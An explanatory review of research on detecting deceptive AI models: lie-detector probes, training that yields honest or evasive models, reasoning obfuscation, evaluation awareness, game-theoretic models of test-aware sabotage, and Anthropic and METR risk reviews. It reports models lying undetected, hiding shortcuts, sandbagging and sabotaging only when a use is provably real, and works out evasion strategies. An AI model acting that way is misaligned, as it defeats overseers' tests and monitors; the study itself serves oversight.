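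To make labeling easier, Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In most of their training examples, the transcript is enough to decide the label. For example, the model may say that a tool succeeded just after the tool reported an error. They estimate that fewer than 1% of their labels are wrong. This approach avoids judging the model's motives, but it leaves out deception by omission or by misleading truths. Smith and colleagues had considered the same approach and thought it would still leave doubts about what the model believes and whether it is role-playing.

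Cooney and colleagues tried to verify the beliefs instead. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief or aim and deny it when asked, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that belief or aim. One model believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. An Apollo-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these models, down from 0.91 on models simply told to lie. The probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat suited these models poorly, giving a hit rate only about four percentage points above the false-alarm rate.

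This method is circular, as its authors acknowledge. Researchers can show that a model holds a hidden belief only if they already have some way to detect the lie, so the test excludes the lies that are hardest to detect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their larger probes on seven types of these models and on the Bird Labs model. AUROCs were above 0.90 for five of the eight, so the weak results in the earlier study were partly due to the probes. But the AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed its hidden goal applied when they asked about it, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation. Even if they are right, few flags from an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model believes what it says or that the probe is missing its lies.

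Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly help as one auditing tool among several, but that current ones cannot support a claim such as 95% confidence that a model lacks a particular goal. The better results since then strengthen the case for using probes to choose which transcripts to read, but do much less to justify clearing a model because it produced few flags. In the example of 1,000 answers, a model that deceives 2% of the time has an 84% chance of reaching 20 flags if the hit rate is 73%. That chance falls to about 7% if the probe's true hit rate for the model's kind of deception is 20%.

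## Training with a lie detector: when the threshold yields honesty or evasion

A developer can use a probe's flags to decide which answers to reward in training. The threshold then affects both how often the trained model lies and how many of its lies the probe catches. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when such training makes a model honest and when it produces one that lies without triggering the detector.

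### A detector backed by costly reviewers

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Someone who doesn't check the facts may prefer a pleasing lie, but checking every answer carefully is too expensive. Cundy and Gleave studied a compromise in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to careful, expensive reviewers and the rest to cheap ones.

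The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's internal log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

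The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels, and simulated the reviewers for most of the rest. A lie that the probe missed earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1, and a lie that it caught earned −1. The simulated reviewers chose between the two answers with probabilities based on these rewards, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. (The paper says they preferred a detected lie 5% of the time, but its formula gives 12%.)

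Cundy and Gleave then trained Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In on-policy training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the rewards they receive. In off-policy training, it learns only from the pairs already in the dataset. Both methods penalise the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and the researchers varied the strength of this penalty.

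A false alarm does much less harm here than when it leads a developer to discard a model. The careful reviewer clears the honest answer, so the developer pays only for the review. But the costs of reviews add up, so developers have a financial reason to keep false alarms rare.

### How the threshold changes the reward for lying

If the hit rate is *h*, a lie earns 2 with probability 1 − h and −1 with probability h, so its average reward is

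2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h.

The truth always earns 1. Lying therefore pays on average only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. More generally, if an undetected lie earns U, the truth T and a detected lie D, the break-even hit rate is

**h\* = (U − T)/(U − D).**

A lower false-alarm limit makes the threshold more lenient, which lowers the hit rate. The table shows two of the limits Cundy and Gleave used for on-policy training.

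| False-alarm limit | Lies caught | Average reward for a lie | Result of on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 68% | −0.04 | About 90% undetected lies with a weak pull, almost none with a strong one |
| 1% | about 91% | −0.73 | Little deception at the default pull, and less dependence on its strength |

Limiting false alarms to 0.1% instead of 1% saves few reviews of honest answers. With 60,000 honest answers and 60,000 lies, the 1% limit would send 540 more honest answers to the reviewers and catch about 13,800 more lies. The saving would be larger if honest answers greatly outnumbered lies. Catching more than 99% of lies would require a false-alarm rate above 10%, which would send more than 6,000 honest answers to the reviewers.

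A limit as low as 0.1% is also hard to set accurately. The researchers chose their thresholds using 325 examples, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from zero. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm.

### Why lying can pay when the detector catches most lies

At a detector hit rate of 68%, a lie gets less reward on average than the truth. Yet some models trained at that hit rate lied almost all the time. The hit rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, and on-policy training can change which lies a model tells.

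Suppose the detector catches 95% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and that the first kind makes up 80% of the lies in the dataset. The overall hit rate is 78%, far above one third. The first kind of lie earns −0.85 on average, but the second earns 1.7, more than telling the truth does. A model that learns to tell only the second kind does better than an honest one, and the detector catches only 10% of its lies.

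In an extreme case from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the monitor could detect some kinds of cheating but never flagged others. When the researchers penalised the flagged cheating, the models ended up with a high rate of the kinds the monitor could not detect.

Checking answers at random avoids this problem, because every lie has the same chance of being checked. But it takes many more reviews. Cundy and Gleave consider a set of 120,000 answers in which 10% are lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would require about 18,000 careful reviews, including those needed to train it. The average reward for a lie would then be −0.4. The same number of random reviews would catch only 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. (The paper gives 1.475, but its formula yields 1.55.) Random checks would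 have to cover a third of all answers, or 40,000, before honesty was rewarded as much as lying.

A larger penalty would reduce the number of random reviews needed. If a detected lie earned −9 instead of −1, the break-even hit rate would fall from one in three to one in eleven, and about 11,000 random reviews would be enough. This assumes that careful reviewers never make mistakes.

### What the trained models did

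When the lie detector caught 95% of lies during on-policy training, the resulting model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% when the detector caught 57%. The deception rate changed abruptly between these two hit rates, and it exceeded 85% in some runs with hit rates below that transition.

The paper gives different figures, about 60%, 70% and 75%, for the hit rate above which training begins to produce honest models. Part of the difference comes from the reward model, a second network that learns to predict the reward for each new answer. With the standard reward model, the threshold was roughly 60%. A more powerful reward model, which learned from the true rewards instead of the reviewers' choices, raised it to about 75%. With the more powerful model, about 25% of answers were deceptive at a hit rate of 88%, and about 90% were deceptive at a hit rate of 70%.

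A high hit rate worked even though an undetected lie still earned the most reward, partly because it left fewer undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. Among 58,500 lies, about 18,700 go undetected at a hit rate of 68%, but only about 5,300 at 91%. The more powerful reward model correctly identified about 70% of undetected lies when the hit rate was near 60%, but only about 35% when it was 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains such a sharp change in behaviour.

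Deception also depended on how strongly training kept the model close to the reference model. The reference model rarely lied, so staying close to it made honesty more likely. When the detector's hit rate was about 70%, strengthening this constraint brought deception down towards zero.

Off-policy training was safer than on-policy training. At realistic hit rates, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive, and this share rose gradually as the hit rate fell. In one run with a hit rate of about 80%, 15% of answers were deceptive. Cundy and Gleave think off-policy training was safer mainly because the model could not try out new answers and learn which ones escaped detection. However, developers may be reluctant to rely on this method because on-policy training usually produces more capable models.

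Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions, so a rate just below 25% is no improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. A difference of a few percentage points therefore means little, but judging errors cannot explain the gap between 8% and 93%.

These results partly contradict MacDermott's assumption that training against a test produces no additional aligned models. At a high enough hit rate, training reduced deception well below the original 22%. But Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, and a model without that training might respond differently.

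It is also unclear whether larger models would do better. Deception showed no clear trend across the three model sizes, although it was low for all of them at hit rates above 90%. The detector was slightly more accurate on larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest and 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters. But a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and developers of leading reasoning models tend to use a weaker pull toward the original model during training.

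Cundy and Gleave recommend a hit rate above 90%, which is demanding. Their detector was applied to the same kind of examples it was trained on. Apollo's probe had a corrected hit rate of 73%, which is within the range where Cundy and Gleave's models switched to deception. The switch may happen at a different hit rate in another task, but a developer could not assume that 73% was safe.

### When false alarms enter the reward

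A developer could save more money by treating every flag as correct. In Cundy and Gleave's main example, with 60,000 lies, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would avoid 48,600 careful reviews. But a flagged honest answer would then receive a reward of −1, the same as a detected lie.

If *f* is the false-alarm rate, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2*f* on average, and the break-even hit rate rises to (1 + 2*f*)/3. A 10% false-alarm rate raises it from 33% to 40%. A stricter threshold catches more lies, but it also makes honesty less rewarding because it flags more truthful answers.

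In preliminary experiments with this cheaper method, most answers were honest when the hit rate was between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became common, deception rose again. At a hit rate of 95%, one model lied much more often than the others. The researchers suggest that the false alarms may have given the reward model extra information about the detector. There were too few runs to confirm this, but the possibility gives developers a reason to review at least some of the flags.

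### The conditions for honesty in a coding task

In DolusChat, the simulated reviewers directly rewarded undetected lies. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a follow-up presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines a coding task in which cheating arises during ordinary training. A model could pass the tests by writing the expected results into its code instead of solving the problem. The researchers trained models with a penalty for triggering a deception probe. Some models remained honest, while others became deceptive in ways the probe missed.

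Training reliably produced honesty when both the pull towards the original model and the penalty for detected deception were strong enough. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind both studies, gives the same two conditions in its newsletter *The Deception Problem*. The result extends Cundy and Gleave's finding about the pull to a more natural task, but it covers only one kind of cheating.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* also found that a probe could stop detecting deception even when training included no penalty for triggering it, because training had changed the model's internal activity. A threshold that gave a 90% hit rate at the start of training may therefore give a much lower one at the end, so the developer has to measure the hit rate again on the trained model.

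*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) varied the size of the penalty and the monitor's threshold. Light, infrequent penalties did not reduce cheating, and the models cheated without needing to evade the monitor. Larger penalties and stricter thresholds suppressed cheating more effectively. But the strength of the monitor's influence on the reward was also weakly correlated with changes in the internal activity that probes read. The researchers warn that too strong an influence could teach a model mainly to evade the monitor.

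Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that better monitors cannot solve the underlying problem. As long as breaking a rule earns more reward, even after penalties, than following it, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make the model better at avoiding detection. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models fit this argument. Their honest models show that training does not always reach the most rewarding behaviour, but a developer who counts on this is depending on the limits of the training method.

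### Google's accidental penalty

Google reported a related problem in October 2026, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and the accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less, but not to take fewer of them.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

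If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence is from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

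### Selection among answers and among eggs

Training makes answers that earn more reward more likely. Reward therefore plays the role that the host's decision to accept or reject an egg plays in the evolution of egg mimicry.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes both processes. The Price equation comes from evolutionary biology, where it gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. In training, it gives the change after one update to the model. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let *ω* be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the question and answer, the change in its average level is

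**ΔT = Cov(ω, s),**

the covariance between the two. If undetected lies make up 5% of answers and an update makes each of them 10% more probable, the covariance is 0.005, so their share rises to 5.5%.

Training can reinforce a trait only if it appears in some of the model's answers. This may help explain why Cundy and Gleave's models stayed honest when the detector had a high hit rate and training kept them close to the original model, since both make undetected lies rarer. But rarity may only delay the problem. If every update raised the odds of an undetected lie by 10%, such lies would grow from one answer in 1,000 to half of all answers in about 73 updates. Starting at one in 10,000 would add only about 24 more.

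Training is also much faster than evolution, in which any inherited improvement in a cuckoo's eggs shows only when her daughters breed. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, after 100 updates the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. Cundy and Gleave's on-policy stage, with 150,000 sampled answers, took about ten hours.

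Unlike a cuckoo, a model can earn a reward by telling the truth, so selection favours honesty if the detector catches more than the break-even share of every kind of lie. A cuckoo has no honest alternative, because it does not raise its own young. Even if hosts reject nearly every egg, a slightly better match still brings more surviving chicks, so strict hosts strengthen selection for mimicry.

The rule for the best threshold takes the base rate of lies and the two score distributions as given, but during training the base rate and the distribution of the lies' scores both depend on the threshold. The table compares the 0.1% and 1% false-alarm limits for 10,000 answers. The first two rows describe a model that lies in 1% of its answers and does not change. The last two assume that training produces a model that lies in 90% of its answers under the lower limit and 8% under the higher one,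 roughly as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, and that the detector misses all of these lies.

| Situation | False-alarm limit | False alarms | Missed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.1% | 10 | 32 |
| Fixed model | 1% | 99 | 9 |
| Model trained against the detector | 0.1% | 1 | 9,000 |
| Model trained against the detector | 1% | 92 | 800 |

The higher limit is worthwhile for the fixed model only if a missed lie is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm, but it is worthwhile for the trained model even if a missed lie is only a ninetieth as bad. An overseer who chose the lower limit by studying the fixed model would avoid a few dozen reviews but end up with thousands more lies.

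The best threshold may change again after training. Most answers from the deceptive model trained at a 57% hit rate scored below the training threshold, but many still scored well above honest answers. A stricter threshold could catch many of these lies. The mostly honest model from off-policy training also had raised scores, however, so that threshold would flag many of its truthful answers. To choose a training threshold, a developer would have to train a model at each candidate threshold and check its answers by another method, because the deceptive models trigger few flags from the detector used in training.

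## Two formal models of an AI that may respond to being tested

A finished AI model, unlike a cuckoo egg, may behave differently if it recognises a test, even without the further training described in the previous section. Two papers from 2025 use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to analyse what an overseer can still learn or control in that case.

### A coding assistant and 1,000 tests

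In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that has built a coding assistant and fears it might deliberately write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. An aligned assistant aims to write secure code, while a misaligned one gains from each insecure program it delivers after release but gains nothing from sabotage in a test.

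The argument requires only that an AI change its behavior when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions whenever their software detected an emissions test. The AI doesn't need to have desires or consciousness.

If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of its programs whether or not it was being tested, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or less than 1 in 20,000. Passing would therefore be strong evidence that an assistant was aligned. If a misaligned assistant instead always recognised a test, it would behave well in all 1,000 and sabotage every program after release. An aligned assistant would also pass, so the probability of misalignment would still be 50%, however many tests the company ran.

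The best case for the company is that its tests look exactly like real use and the assistant remembers nothing from one input to the next. A misaligned assistant then has to sabotage at the same rate, *d*, in both settings. With N tests, the average number of insecure programs it delivers is

(1 − d)^N × 10,000d.

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing. The product is largest when d = 1/(N + 1), or about one program in 1,000 when there are 1,000 tests. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it does, it delivers about ten insecure programs instead of 10,000. A pass lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 27%.

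This assumes that the assistant gains nothing from delivering secure programs. If a secure program were worth more to it than about a thousandth of an insecure one, its best policy would be never to sabotage, because getting caught would forfeit all 10,000 uses. The tests would then detect nothing, but the assistant would do no harm.

### When more tests catch fewer misaligned models

In a more realistic version of the model, some inputs contain proof of whether they come from a test or from real use, and the rest contain no clue. The table compares the results when 1% of real uses contain such proof and tests never do with the results when tests look exactly like real use.

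| Tests | No clues: chance of detection | No clues: insecure programs if released | 1% of real uses recognisable: chance of detection | 1% of real uses recognisable: insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 909 | 57% | 909 |
| 50 | 63% | 196 | 39% | 196 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10 | 0% | 100 |

Without clues, running more than about 50 tests hardly changes the chance of detection, because a misaligned assistant sabotages less often as the number of tests rises. The extra tests still reduce the harm that an undetected assistant does.

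When some real uses contain proof that they are real, running more tests lowers the chance of catching the assistant. With ten tests, the assistant gains by sometimes sabotaging without that proof. With 99 or more, it does best to sabotage only when it has proof, so no test catches it and further tests don't reduce the harm. If the company runs 1,000 tests, proof in just one in 1,000 real uses is enough to make every test uninformative.

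More tests do help if the assistant can recognise some inputs as tests but can never confirm that an input is a real use. Suppose it recognises 9,999 of every 10,000 tests. It will then sabotage every input that it doesn't recognise as a test, so 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of catching it, and 5,000 tests have about a 39% chance.

An overseer may therefore gain more by removing clues that reveal real use than by adding tests. For this reason, Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose making real deployments look more like safety tests. They note that nobody has rigorously measured how well models recognise deployment.

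The model also assumes that the company notices every act of sabotage. If some harmful programs look innocent, a misaligned assistant can write those in both tests and real use, and testing will not catch it. The calculations leave out false alarms. An aligned assistant that wrote one insecure program in 1,000 by mistake would fail at least one of the 1,000 tests 63% of the time, as often as the misaligned assistant in the no-clue case.

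### How often current models recognise tests

Models can often tell current tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on how well models would notice tests without being asked.

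Kovařík and colleagues' result depends less on this average than on whether a few real uses can't be mistaken for tests. If the models' ratings followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean that about 2% of real uses were rated less test-like than 99.99% of tests. The study cannot show whether this is so, because its ratings came from at most five yes-or-no questions per transcript, which allow only six different scores.

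Making tests more realistic helps somewhat. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to compare simulated safety audits with real conversations. The models ranked the audit as more realistic in only 1% to 14% of pairs, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. When the AI system running the audit revised each step using the tested model's feedback, the range rose to 6% to 26%.

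In the more realistic audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions nobody had asked for. But the revisions changed the situations as well as their realism, so test recognition may not explain these differences.

A model's awareness of being tested matters to an overseer only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own analysis, this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in one test environment. Telling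 Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while telling Fable 5.1 the same thing cut its rate only from 57% to 53%.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse on decisions in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving its success rate in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is, which could lead an overseer to discard it by mistake.

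Current models can often distinguish tests from real use, and some change their behaviour in response. These studies do not show that any model follows a consistent strategy to protect a hidden aim, as the misaligned assistant does. The assumption that a model has no memory of its tests probably holds when each conversation starts afresh, but not if the developer lets the model keep notes between tasks.

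### What the threshold formula still gives

The first section's rule for rejecting a model still holds if the likelihood ratio reflects how deceptive models score on this test with this threshold in place. The break-even probability is still A/(A + M). If the base rate is 50%, the break-even probability is 10%, and deceptive models always recognise the test and pass, the overseer should discard even a model that passes.

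An evaluator can also decline to draw a conclusion. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

The formula no longer gives the best threshold in a single step, because moving the threshold can change how deceptive models score. Suppose 10% of honest models fail a test by mistake and no deceptive model fails. A pass then raises the probability of deception from 50% to 53%, so the formula implies the overseer should prefer models that fail. But if the overseer adopted that policy, deceptive models would have a reason to fail too. The overseer therefore has to predict how models would respond to each possible threshold and compare the total losses.

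The harm from a miss may also depend on the test. In the no-clue example, increasing the number of tests from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the hit rate but reduces the harm of a missed assistant from 909 insecure programs to 10. A calculation that treated M as fixed would undervalue the extra tests.

The overseer also cannot determine from test scores alone how much a model's behaviour will differ between tests and deployment, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves. Measuring this gap requires evidence from real use. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI has started to track the gap.

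### Limiting an AI's influence

An overseer who cannot tell whether an AI is aligned can still limit its influence. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this option with an example from medicine. A hospital knows that a share *p* of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it counts as 1, treating one who doesn't counts as −1, and not treating counts as 0.

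The hospital gives the AI one more patient attribute, such as a pattern in heartbeat records, that divides the patients into two groups. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the hospital treats any group where the reported share is at least half. An aligned AI reports the true shares. A misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible, but its report has to match the overall share of patients who need treatment, which the hospital already knows.

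Suppose that 30% of patients need treatment. If the hospital ignores the AI, it treats nobody and its payoff is 0 whether or not the AI is aligned. Fudenberg and Liang call this the distrust point, (0, 0), where the first number is the worst-case payoff and the second is the best-case payoff. The hospital could instead use an attribute that singles out 30% of patients. At best, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, and the average payoff per patient is 0.3. At worst, none of them need it but the AI reports that they all do, and the average payoff is −0.3. These two payoffs give the trust point, (−p, p), where p is 0.3 here.

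An attribute that singles out a smaller share, *q*, gives (−q, q). This lies on the straight line between the two points. When *p* is below one third, every efficient choice lies on this line, so the hospital cannot improve the best case without worsening the worst case by the same amount. A hospital that will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients should choose an attribute that singles out no more than 10%.

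This limit works because the AI cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%. To do that, it would have to report that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, but the hospital knows the true figure is 30%. The protection is weaker when more patients need treatment. If 40% do and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, a misaligned AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment. This matches the known total, so the hospital treats 60% of its patients, and in the worst case none of those treated need it.

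Partial influence is not always the best choice, however. If the AI is misaligned with probability α, the average payoff on the line is

(1 − α)q − αq = q(1 − 2α).

The hospital should give the AI as much influence as the trust point allows when α is below 50%, and none when α is above 50%. If a needless treatment did nine times as much harm as a necessary one did good, the threshold would be 10%. Both thresholds come from the same break-even formula used for rejection, A/(A + M), applied here to influence.

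An intermediate limit on the AI's influence makes sense if the overseer cannot accept more than a certain amount of harm, or if harm grows faster than influence. Suppose full influence would bring a gain of 1 from an aligned AI and a loss of 9 from a misaligned one, and α is 20%. If the gain and loss are both proportional to influence, the AI should have no influence. If the loss instead grows with the square of influence, the best level is about 22% of full influence.

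The hospital can also do better if it can limit how misleading the attribute is. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. In the basic model, every point on the line has an average payoff of zero. Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital gains by choosing an attribute for which some patients in each group are sure to need treatment. Here, the best attribute singles out about 16% of patients and guarantees that at least 16% of each group need treatment. The payoff is then 0.16 at best and −0.11 at worst, so partial influence is better than either extreme. The hospital must be able to verify the guarantee without relying on the AI.

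Unlike a test, a limit on influence still works if the AI recognises every attempt to examine it. But the overseer needs some estimate of α to decide how much influence to allow, and test results may provide little information about it. The model covers only a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned with the hospital or fully opposed to it. It assumes that the AI only gives advice, that the hospital has reliable records to check that advice against, and that each mistake harms one patient. An AI that advises on routine cases might come close to meeting these conditions. An agent that edits files and runs commands does not, because a single action could do widespread damage. Its overseer would have to limit what each task can affect as well as how many tasks it handles.

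## Keeping or withdrawing a model in practice: Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The company that builds a commercial AI model usually oversees it, and two companies have published accounts of deciding whether to keep a model in use. In 2026 Anthropic kept using models that it could not prove were aligned, because it judged the risk of catastrophe low. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it.

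### Anthropic's case for keeping its models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. As of July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company changed the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data.

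Anthropic's argument has eight parts, some about how likely misalignment is and others about how much harm a misaligned model could do. For example, Anthropic argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. On harm, Anthropic thinks its models probably lack the "strong covert capabilities" needed to do serious damage unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. If misalignment were pervasive and unnoticed, it thinks those controls would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

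Anthropic bases the claim about pervasive misalignment on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the training that these models received, and its tests of the finished models. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely", but it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". That could be justified if the four were independent. If the probability of misalignment started at 50%, four independent pieces of evidence, each three times as probable if the model is aligned, would lower it to about 1%. If two of them added nothing to the other two, it would be 10%. Some overlap is likely, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models came partly from similar tests.

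In an earlier assessment, Anthropic reported that a model would take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that previous versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. The company did not think this behavior made seriously harmful actions much more likely.

### Why METR agreed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led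 them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but altered none of their conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and had no right to veto their reports.

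METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that the model could not do such work.

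When a model is weak, the loss from a miss, M, is small, which raises the break-even threshold A/(A + M). If a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should keep any model whose probability of misalignment is below 20%. By METR's reasoning, the models were worth keeping because a miss would do limited harm, even though nobody had shown that deception was rare.

The same evidence may not be enough to justify keeping a more capable model. Suppose the first model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a miss with its successor would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls from 20% to 1%, so the developer would need evidence strong enough to cut the odds of misalignment to an eleventh of what they were. This assumes that the possible harm grows faster than the model's value. A more capable model also earns more, which makes it more expensive to discard,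 and if A and M both tripled, the threshold would not change. But a new ability to cause a catastrophe could raise M far more than A.

An argument from limited capability also requires the overseer to know where the limits are. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared far more information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic had concluded that the July models had not crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

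The estimates of capability and alignment are also linked, because a deceptive model may have a reason to do badly on a capability test. The overseer is therefore most likely to underestimate M when the model is deceptive.

### How much clean evidence a strict threshold needs

A developer that can no longer rely on limited capability has to show that misbehaviour is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests this would take. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.)

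Kaur compares two hypotheses. An unsafe model does something harmful in a share *p* of trials, and an acceptable one does so half as often. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

Suppose releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The developer should release the model only once the odds that it is unsafe are at or below 1/L, which is the rule A/(A + M) written as odds. If L is 100 and the odds start even, the clean trials have to reduce them a hundredfold. The second column below gives Kaur's figures for this case. The other columns use the same method but change one assumption at a time.

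| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean trials needed | If a miss is 1,000 times as costly | If the prior probability is 10% | If an acceptable model never does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 1,372 | 478 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 13,806 | 4,813 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 138,145 | 48,156 | 46,050 |

If a miss is ten times as bad, the number of trials needed rises by only half, but if the harm is ten times as rare, it rises tenfold. Stricter thresholds are therefore practical when misaligned models misbehave often, while a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 trials is hard to rule out at any strict threshold.

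Comparing *p* with half of *p* suits a developer that wants to show that a new model is safer than an old one, but it fits decisions about deception less well. Halving the harm hardly makes a model safe if the old one was a hundred times too harmful to release, and an honest model should not systematically deceive anyone. The comparison in the last column is closer to that case and needs about half as many trials.

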